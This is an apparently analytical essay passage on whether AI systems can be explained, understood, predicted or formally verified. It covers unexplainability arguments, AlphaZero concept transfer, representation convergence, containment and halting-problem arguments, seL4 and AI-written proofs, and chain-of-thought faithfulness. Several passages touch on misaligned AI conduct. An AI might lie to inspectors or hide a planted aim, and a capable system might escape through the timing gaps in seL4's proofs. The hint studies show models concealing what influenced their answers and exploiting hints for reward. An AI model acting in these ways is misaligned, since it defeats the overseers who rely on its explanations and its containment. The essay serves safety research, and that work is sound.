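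The argument for unexplainability starts from the many factors behind a large network's decision. Listing them all would amount to copying the network, which explains nothing. A shorter explanation leaves some out, so Yampolskiy concludes that it is inaccurate. His example is a lender whose network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that names only the top one or two ignores the rest, even though the decision might have been different without them.

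The last step of Yampolskiy's argument treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one. Suppose a lender adds or subtracts points for each of 100 facts about an applicant and approves anyone who scores above zero. One applicant's debts subtract 6, missed payments subtract 3, and the other 98 facts add 4 in total, for a score of −5. A short, true explanation is that the debts and missed payments outweighed everything in the applicant's favour. For another applicant, the two largest facts add 3 and the other 98 each subtract a little, 8 in total. The score is also −5, but no one or two facts explain it. Yampolskiy's argument works only for the second applicant, so its force depends on how often real decisions are spread across many small factors. Claude's answer about the capital of Texas had a short explanation that was correct but incomplete, while the count of 286,000 neurons per token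 in a large Gemma model suggests that much of the computation is spread out in this way.

Yampolskiy also appeals to a theorem about compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If a decision and the model behind it are written as one long string, some such strings will have no shorter equivalent. But the strings that cannot be compressed are the ones without patterns, and a network that does well on new cases must have found patterns. The theorem does not show whether its decisions can be compressed enough for a person to understand. An AI could also restrict itself to decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy objects that it would then sometimes have to pass over the best decision, which would make it less effective but still able to explain what it does.

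Safety rarely requires a fully accurate explanation. The doctor who looked at the pneumonia model needed to see only the rule about asthma. An inspector who wants to know whether a model is concealing an aim needs an explanation that is accurate about that, even if it omits how the model chooses adjectives. But someone other than the system under inspection has to establish that the omitted part is harmless because, as Yampolskiy points out, an advanced AI could tailor convincing lies to each listener.

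### Limits of the human mind

One of several arguments for incomprehensibility is about intelligence. Universities expect higher test scores for harder subjects, and since nobody has scored an IQ above 250, Yampolskiy predicts that people can't understand any concept that requires more than that. But an IQ score ranks people against each other and doesn't measure the difficulty of ideas. Teenagers now learn calculus at school, though it took Newton and Leibniz to invent it. Yampolskiy accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, but thinks both could take more than the smartest human has.

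Another argument is that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. Notation gets around much of this limit, because people can write down what they can't remember and use one symbol for a structure with many parts. Long multiplication, for example, is much easier with modern numerals than with Roman ones. Teams extend the limit further, as with the game engine that no single programmer understands. But a team helps only if the idea divides into parts that people can understand separately. If every part depends on all the others, the team can't understand much more than its best member could alone.

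Yampolskiy also uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about numbers have no proof within a given formal system. He treats decisions as conjectures and explanations as proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. This confuses explaining a decision with checking a result. A machine that declares a conjecture true does so through a finite calculation, so there is an answer to why it did, whether or not the conjecture has a proof. And if no proof exists, the machine doesn't have one either, so the theorem gives it no advantage over people.

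One argument compares minds to classes of computer. A machine with a fixed, finite memory can't check whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth, no matter how long it runs, but a slightly more powerful type of machine can. Yampolskiy suggests that people will be similarly unable to follow a superintelligence, then concedes that in theory, "given infinite time", both belong to the same class. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out every step of any program, but following every step doesn't guarantee understanding, as with one second of Stockfish's search.

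### New, long and unteachable ideas

It helps to separate three things that "beyond human understanding" might mean.

- A *new* idea is one that nobody has had but that teaching would convey. In one chess position, most players would press their attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board, and a strong player can see why after studying the continuation.
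- A *long* idea consists of steps that people can follow but has too many of them to hold in mind. Computers have solved every chess ending with seven pieces or fewer by working backwards from checkmate, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. Anyone can play through the moves, but nobody has found a plan that connects them all.
- An *unteachable* idea is one that no amount of teaching would convey. No trainer, however patient, could get a dog to understand prime numbers.

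Yampolskiy's comparison with a child who asks where babies come from doesn't show that people will face ideas they can't be taught, because the child can learn about DNA later. A dog is a better comparison, but dogs lack the language and writing that people use to extend their understanding.

Nobody could explain an idea that people cannot grasp, so evidence that such ideas exist would have to be indirect. Researchers would need to find a machine concept with a clear effect, such as improving the decisions of other machines that learn it. They would then have to try teaching it to talented people, with plenty of time and several methods, and find that these people did no better than others who had studied something unrelated. They would also have to show that the idea was not just too long for people to keep in mind, perhaps by teaching it to a small network with little memory. Even then,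 a better teaching method might later succeed.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The closest anyone has come to this test is an experiment in which four grandmasters studied ideas from AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first looked for signs that people could learn anything new from AlphaZero. They ran 17,184 positions from its own games through its network, did the same with positions from human games, and counted the independent directions in the activations. One late layer had 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. This is only a rough indication, because an extra direction may not be a useful idea.

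To find individual concepts, they used the fact that AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. They looked for a direction v in the activations such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every move, where z⁺ are the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ those along a rejected one. If the plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that satisfied these conditions, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours a concept with few ingredients. They used only positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed, because such positions were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late.

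Most of the resulting directions were useless for teaching. The researchers tested each concept by training an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's moves on positions that illustrated the concept, then checking whether it found the right moves in new examples. They compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also dropped any concept that they could reconstruct as well from the directions in human games as from those in AlphaZero's, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder and would leave about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

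The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all past or current world champions in some form of the game. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. The researchers never named or described the concepts. The players matched AlphaZero's move in 13 of the 52 first puzzles and 24 of the 51 new ones. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

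Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and that average, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three times its standard error, which is encouraging but far from conclusive for such a small sample.

The ideas were mostly unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses its bishop to provoke a pawn move that prepares a queen sacrifice several moves later. White stands better after the sacrifice if the pawn has moved, but is otherwise lost. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved valuing space over material. Schut and colleagues report that a player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson,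 but afterwards rejected the right move in another because Black could try to hold on to an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook Black used to do this was badly placed.

The experiment had no human control group. The researchers compared their artificial student with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players may therefore have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who already search for such moves. However, the scores may also understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

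The results are reasonable evidence that some of a superhuman system's new ideas are teachable. They provide little evidence about unteachable ones, because the researchers selected for teachability. An unteachable idea might be among the 97.6% they discarded, though many of those were probably familiar or applied to only one position. The five concepts that the artificial student learned but the grandmasters did not are more suggestive of unteachable ideas. But each player had only four puzzles from which to learn a concept and limited time to study them, so these failures have more ordinary explanations.

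### The case for shared concepts

Chess is only one game, and how often machines will have alien ideas in other areas depends on why minds have the concepts they do. John Wentworth, who argued that neural networks are no less interpretable than logic, has also given a reason to expect machines to share our concepts, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. He starts from the observation that most details of a thing don't affect anything far away from it. The air in a balloon contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are almost all that anyone outside needs to know. Wentworth proposes that a great many things can be summarized this briefly, that human concepts mostly correspond to these summaries, and that a wide range of learning systems will discover the same ones.

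If he is right, an AI that learns about forests will probably have a concept of a tree, and inspectors can hope to find it. But a good summary depends on what a mind can measure and what it wants to predict, so a machine with finer instruments might have less use for our summaries. The hypothesis is also most convincing for physical objects, and inspectors are often looking for something less tangible, such as honesty.

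*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes a similar idea, that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and supports it with measurements. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they listed the ten images that the vision model represented most similarly and the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly, then calculated what share of the two lists matched. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. More capable language models scored higher, up to 0.16. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more.

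Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models' representations might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also show mathematically that convergence would happen in an idealised world. There, certain training methods make the similarity between the representations of two things equal, apart from a constant, to log[P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]. The ratio inside the logarithm measures how much more often the two things occur together than chance would predict. If snow appears in 2% of scenes, sledges in 1% and both in 0.5%, the ratio is 25. Photographs and descriptions give the same ratio, provided that every event has exactly one of each. Real data doesn't meet that condition, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not convey a total solar eclipse and that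 a picture cannot easily convey a belief in freedom of speech.

Later work has cast doubt on these measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise by chance when networks have more neurons per layer, and that taking the best match among many pairs of layers raises them further. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs of images and captions and measured the scores that remained. After the correction, the evidence that models converge on the same overall arrangement largely disappeared. The models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

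Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour is often not very near. When they searched 15 million items, the agreement score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their scores in the larger collections, so the drop isn't just a result of a harder test. For a captioned photograph of a car, a vision model might find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make. The lower score is still far above chance, so the models do share broad categories.

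Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, advised three of the four researchers behind the original hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), he finds it more productive to study where models differ, while Phillip Isola, the hypothesis's senior author, thinks that common features explain more. Both may be right about science, but an inspector should focus on the differences, as Efros does, because the worrying concepts are the ones that models don't share.

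Some objections are philosophical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not show that two models represent the same thing. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models are aligned with each other but denies that they are converging on reality, because the world's statistics are not themselves a representation.

These studies mainly compare machines with other machines, which is the larger problem when judging whether people can understand machines. People also took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the models may share categories because they learned them from us. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* provides better evidence because it found human concepts in a self-taught engine. Its findings suggest that at least some concepts come from the problem rather than from people.

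### Alien patterns and new words

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that machines can use concepts people don't have. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network mistake a dog for a cat, for example. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's mistake and trained a new network on the results. To a person, nearly all the labels were wrong. Yet the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, so it must have learned faint patterns that really do distinguish cats from dogs.

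People can't see these patterns because human eyesight is limited. Physicists understand ultraviolet light well even though nobody can see it. If instruments could isolate and enlarge the patterns, the patterns might turn out to be new ideas or long ones.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. They think it could seem to narrow while machines were catching up with people, but a superhuman machine by definition does things people don't know how to do. This doesn't quite follow, because a machine can be superhuman through speed alone. Early chess engines beat the best players using human ideas and a vast amount of calculation.

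Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for machine concepts. Researchers who find a neuron that tracks whether a review is positive will be tempted to call it a "sentiment" neuron, and a new word would remind them that it may not match what people mean by sentiment. Words also make long ideas manageable. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a description every time, and they could not form "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, though, that people may be able to refer to a concept before they know what it means.

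Researchers added new words to the vocabulary of Gemma, an open model from Google, training only the numbers that represent each word and leaving the model's weights unchanged. For one word, they had Gemma rate its own answers and used the best and worst as examples. When they asked for answers that were extremely good in this new sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. In one case, they asked for the opposite in a tiramisu recipe, and Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest.

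In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked the model what its new words meant. They then replaced each word with the model's English description and measured the effect on its answers. Across seven concepts, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour on average, and the descriptions produced 83%. The small gap is evidence against the need for new words, but people had chosen these concepts, such as flattery and brevity, so English was likely to be adequate for them.

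Single-word synonyms did much worse on average, but one had a surprisingly large effect. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of answers from Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, because people see no connection between "lack" and brevity. But anyone can learn in a few seconds that these models treat the word that way. Stronger evidence for ideas that people can't be taught would be a word that reliably changed a model's behaviour in a way that neither the model nor any person could describe.

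## Whether a more capable system can be predicted

People may be able to predict what a machine will do even if they can't follow its ideas. A chess beginner, for example, knows that Stockfish will beat the world champion. But several well-known arguments seem to show that prediction must fail once a system is capable enough, and some people conclude from them that nobody could ever guarantee the safety of a superintelligent machine.

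### Predicting a better player

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. Vinge came to think that writers face this problem whenever they imagine minds greater than their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this idea into an argument about chess, which appears in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, part of an online reference on AI alignment that he largely wrote.

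If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. So you can't predict every move of a program that plays better than you, even if you wrote it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification "without machine aid", since anyone with a copy of the program can run it to find the move.

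The argument is sound, but it rules out very little. People can still predict many individual chess moves, such as recapturing a queen. They can also predict perfect play in games simple enough for them to solve, such as noughts and crosses, where a careful child can play as well as any machine.

People can predict the result of a chess game even when they can't predict the moves. Under the usual rating system, the stronger player can expect a share of the points equal to

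E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the gap in rating. A gap of 200 points gives 76%, 400 points gives 91% and 800 points gives 99%. As the gap grows, the weaker player gets worse at guessing the moves but surer of losing.

Arbital illustrates how odd this is with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that the move is better than you realized, whereas you would consider the same move a blunder if RandomBlue made it. You judge them differently because you also know that Deep Blue picks its moves in order to win.

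It is harder to know what a trained system is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the program. Leela's makers only trained it towards moves that led to wins, and its network acquired a preference for safe moves that sometimes makes it miss a checkmate. Nobody wrote down a language model's goals either, and auditors who looked for an aim planted in one model failed to find it when they could only talk to the model. If people know that a system is very capable but not what it is trying to achieve, they can predict that it will probably succeed, but not what the result will be.

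People may also know what a system can't do without being able to predict what it will do. In an example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a novice playing a chess program can't imagine every move it might make, but knows that it won't reach out and knock over the board. The novice doesn't need a theory of how the program thinks, because the program can only output moves. If an AI can run code and send messages, somebody would have to examine software to establish its limits.

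### A checker for every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no procedure could reliably predict what a more capable system will do. They start from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If a program H could, someone could write a program D that takes any program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when it runs on its own code. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D runs on its own code, it stops exactly when H outputs no, so H is wrong about D.

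Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program Harm(R, D) always gives the right answer to whether program R will harm people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T stops, carries out some harmful act.
3. T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops on I, and otherwise does none.
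4. Running Harm on HaltHarm would then reveal whether T stops on I. No program can reveal that for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

This argument applies to more than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, none can tell whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that Rice's theorem covers only behaviour. Anyone can check whether a program has more than 100 states by counting them, but safety depends on what the program does.

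Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no control procedure could both let the machine act when its actions are harmless and stop it when they aren't.

### Programs that people can prove safe

The halting argument shows that every checker fails on some program, but not necessarily one that anybody wants to run. A program could, for example, try all positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and delete a hospital's records if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. From 1637 until the 1990s, nobody could have proved this program harmless. Andrew Wiles then proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the program will never find such numbers, and he didn't need a method that works for all programs to do it.

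*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes the general point that certainty about a program's safety requires a proof. A program is safe if it breaks no rule at any step on any input, so one bad run can refute its safety, but no number of good runs can establish it. Some safe programs have no proof of safety within a given set of axioms, and nobody can say in advance when to stop looking for one. A developer can run only programs that come with proofs, though this means rejecting some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues ruled out a checker that always answers correctly with yes or no, but not one that may also answer "don't know".

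Such a checker will sometimes miss things that people can see. Suppose a program runs the checker on itself, does harm if the checker answers that it is harmless, and otherwise stops. A checker that never makes mistakes has to answer "don't know", so the program stops without doing harm. A person who trusts the checker can work out that the program is harmless, but the checker can't report this without becoming wrong. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves more generally that an AI can't at once be accurate, trusted and as good as people at spotting harmful programs. This limits how useful a checker can be, but it need not make anyone less safe, since a developer can refuse to run whatever the checker can't approve.

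Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop, to illustrate how hard it is to predict even tiny programs. They reported that people believed about 40 programs with only five states would never stop, but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. Rice's theorem didn't prevent this, because the collaborators had a fixed list of programs and could invent a new method for each difficult one.

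Useful software can also be provable. The kernel seL4 is the innermost program of an operating system and keeps the other programs apart. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, verified 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C code with 200,000 lines of proof. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. The proof shows that the code does what its specification describes and nothing else. Its developers report on the seL4 website that nobody has found the verified code departing from the specification since they completed this proof in 2009. They have found small defects in the unverified parts, such as the code that starts the kernel.

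The seL4 kernel is a counterexample to one step in the case against containment. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on a superintelligence's ability to run any program. But seL4 can host any program that fits in the computer's memory, and its proofs show, without predicting what the programs will do, that none can change another's data without authorisation if people set the system up correctly. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs, finished showing that on one common type of processor the programs also can't read each other's data without authorisation.

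These guarantees depend on assumptions about the machine. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware has to work as the model describes, and the proof of secrecy doesn't cover timing, so one program could still signal to another by varying how long its operations take. A very capable system trying to get out would look for gaps like these. Proofs narrow the search for them from thousands of lines of code to a short list of assumptions.

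Proofs used to be too expensive for most software, but AI has changed that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic staff and the company Theorem had the model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They took existing tests that feed a library many odd inputs to try to make it crash, and turned each test into a statement about all inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for 239 such tests, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

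*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs in a few weeks. Nobody needs to read them, because a small program called Rocq checks every step. The proofs apply to a model of one kind of processor and of the Linux operating system, and the libraries they cover may have other bugs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes similar work at Google on the unmodified code that encrypts messages for the app Signal. Those 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Alfonseca and colleagues had written that formal verification was available only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. That now looks too pessimistic about ordinary software.

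Gumbau Mezquita objects that an advanced AI may rewrite itself, and proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. On this view, people can be sure a system will stay safe only once it has stopped changing its behaviour. But the theorem assumes a way of changing that turns at least some safe systems into unsafe ones, and designers can choose one that doesn't. For example, a thermostat could revise its own rules every night but pass its output through a fixed component that keeps the setting between 15 and 25 degrees. Even if the thermostat never stops changing, the setting will stay in range, provided that it can't rewrite the fixed component. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair, but how much generality a designer gives up depends on the restriction.

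### Learned systems in an open world

Nobody has proved anything about Claude comparable to the proofs Claude wrote about 123 libraries. Undecidability is not the reason. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of steps and always stops. If its input has a fixed size, a computer could in principle check the output for every possible input. In practice there are too many inputs to check. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

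Researchers can prove whether a network obeys a rule when the network is small and the rule is clear. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each had 300 neurons and took in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Engineers could specify what advice the networks should give because they can calculate which aircraft are on a collision course.

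Nobody can state what good behaviour is for an assistant that talks to millions of people about anything. Whether "take two tablets" is harmful advice depends on the tablets, the patient and what the patient took an hour ago. None of that is in the output, and some of it isn't in the prompt either. A proof that a model never gives harmful advice would need a definition of harm, as well as the kind of world model that guaranteed safe AI relies on. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* says that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *Safety Is Π₁* makes an adequate definition one of the conditions for a proof to guarantee anything about the real system.

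This problem becomes more prominent as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as AI takes over the work of proving, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the proofs for Signal support their claim. Agents found those proofs by themselves, while a person guided the writing of the specifications.

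Melo and colleagues suggest a way to avoid verifying the network. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system's output then always passes the judge's checks, whatever the network does. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly recommends certifying individual cases rather than trying to describe all acceptable behaviour in advance. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the main difficulty. They also warn that the guarantee can fail when a model acts in a loop, reading the results of one action before it chooses the next. For example, a judge might approve each of a hundred small payments that together empty an account. A designer can add rules about cumulative effects, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of.

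Designers can state narrower rules precisely, such as that an AI must never write outside one folder, contact a computer that isn't on a list or spend more than a set amount. A verified kernel could enforce some of these rules. It could stop an AI from altering another program's files, but it couldn't detect a lie in a message to a permitted person.

### Processes that nobody can shortcut

Even if people knew a system's code, goal and surroundings, they might have no faster way to find out what it will do than to go through all the steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such a process *computationally irreducible*.

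Simple examples come from rows of black and white cells that all change at each step, starting from a single black cell. Under one rule, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. This process has a shortcut, so we can know without working through the steps that after 1,024 of them exactly two cells are black, one 1,024 places to the left of the start and the other 1,024 places to the right. Under another rule, called Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour was black becomes black only if the cell itself and its right neighbour were both white. If the left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black unless it and its right neighbour were both white. When each new row is drawn below the last, the column under the starting cell looks random. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about this column, including whether any shortcut exists for computing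 it.

Some critics of interpretability expect advanced AI to be irreducible too. They compare an AI acting in the world to an ecosystem, where so many parts interact that researchers can often explain events afterwards that they couldn't have predicted. If the comparison holds, even researchers with a complete map of a model's circuits could not predict what it will do any faster than by running it in the same surroundings. These critics would put more effort into simple safeguards, such as limiting the actions a system can take.

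Even if a system were irreducible, much about it could still be predicted, as Rule 30 shows. About half the cells in the first million steps of its middle column are black. After t steps, no cell more than t places from the start can be black, because a cell affects only its immediate neighbours at each step. The first prediction is an average and the second is a bound. Scientists often predict averages. Ecologists, for example, can forecast roughly which species a forest will contain, though not which tree will fill a particular gap.

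For safety, a bound that holds in every case, like the limit on how far Rule 30 can spread, is more useful than an average. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. A million test conversations would have a 37% chance of missing the behavior. If the tests do reveal the rate, the developer can predict about a thousand incidents in every billion conversations, but not which conversations they will occur in. That prediction is useful if each incident is minor, but it doesn't help if a single one is a catastrophe.

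Language models are also probably not irreducible in the relevant sense. Companies often speed up a large model by having a much smaller one guess its next few tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. This saves time only because many of the guesses are right, so the small model can predict much of what the large one writes with far less computation. But it can't reliably predict whole answers. If it were right 80% of the time, independently for each token, it would get 100 tokens in a row right about twice in ten billion attempts. The tokens it misses may also be the ones where the large model's greater ability matters, as Vinge's argument would suggest.

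Knowing a system's mechanism can also provide shortcuts for predicting what it will do. The OpenAI researchers who traced how a small network closes lists couldn't have predicted everything it does, but they foresaw one of its mistakes. Irreducibility would count against using interpretability to forecast a system's whole future, but most researchers don't hope to do that. It would be a much weaker objection to using interpretability to check whether a model is pursuing a hidden aim.

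### What is impossible and what is only difficult

Nobody can predict every move of a better player unaided. No checker can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. If a process is irreducible, nobody can learn its exact state in advance without doing as much work as the process does. These limits are real, but they apply only to someone who wants every move, all programs or the exact state.

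Proving that a particular system will stay within a stated limit is difficult but possible. The difficulty grows with the size of the system, though AI is now reducing it quickly for ordinary software. A faster prover doesn't solve the separate problem of stating the right limit, because people have to decide what they want to rule out. Predicting what a system will achieve is easy if its goal is known and it is far more capable than its opponents, as in chess, but the goal of a trained system is uncertain.

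Running a copy of an AI is often the best way to predict what it will do, and for most purposes it is good enough. It works less well when the AI's environment includes people, who can't be copied, or when the AI can tell a test from real use. A developer who wants to know how a model would use control of a power grid can test it on a simulated grid, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation. Before giving the model control of the real grid, the developer would need a proven limit on what it can do to the grid, or good evidence about its goals.

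## Whether machines can explain themselves

A language model, unlike a chess engine, will answer in plain English when asked why it did something. If these answers were reliable, people could learn a model's reasons without tracing its circuits, and would have less need to run a copy to find out what it will do. Many researchers already treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this practice, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built such reasoning into a model or dataset also described it as a way to make the model interpretable. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did.

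### Accounts given before, after and from inside

A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. The model reads this text as it continues, so it can influence the answer. A user can also ask the model afterwards how it reached its answer, but the account it gives can't have influenced that answer. People can also ask a model about its present internal state, such as whether it is thinking about a particular word.

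A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones and carried the 1, as children are taught to do at school. When the researchers traced its computation, they found that one group of features had roughly estimated the sum while another had worked out its last digit. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to add separately.

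People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that position could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out a plausible reason for it. But Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their steps more accurately when they think aloud during a task than when they explain their reasons later. By analogy, a chain of thought might be more trustworthy than an explanation that a model gives afterwards.

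### Planting a hint

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what caused the output. Researchers can seldom observe the cause directly, so they introduce a known one. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint was probably the cause, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

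Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases in which it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models that had learned in training to exploit the hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

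Young repeated the hint test on 12 open models, asking each one 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times, or in about 29% of the hinted runs. In those cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). The rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The low figures from 2025 are therefore not typical of all models. They are also hard to compare with other results, because three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

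Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the answer text. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer gets a much less complete account than a developer who can read the thinking.

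These tests may be weak evidence about tasks that take many steps, a limitation that matters for safety. A model can use a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint.

### Reasoning that a model has to write down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a model's thinking might appear in its text. The model may tend to think out loud even when it doesn't need to, or it may be unable to do the task without doing so. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

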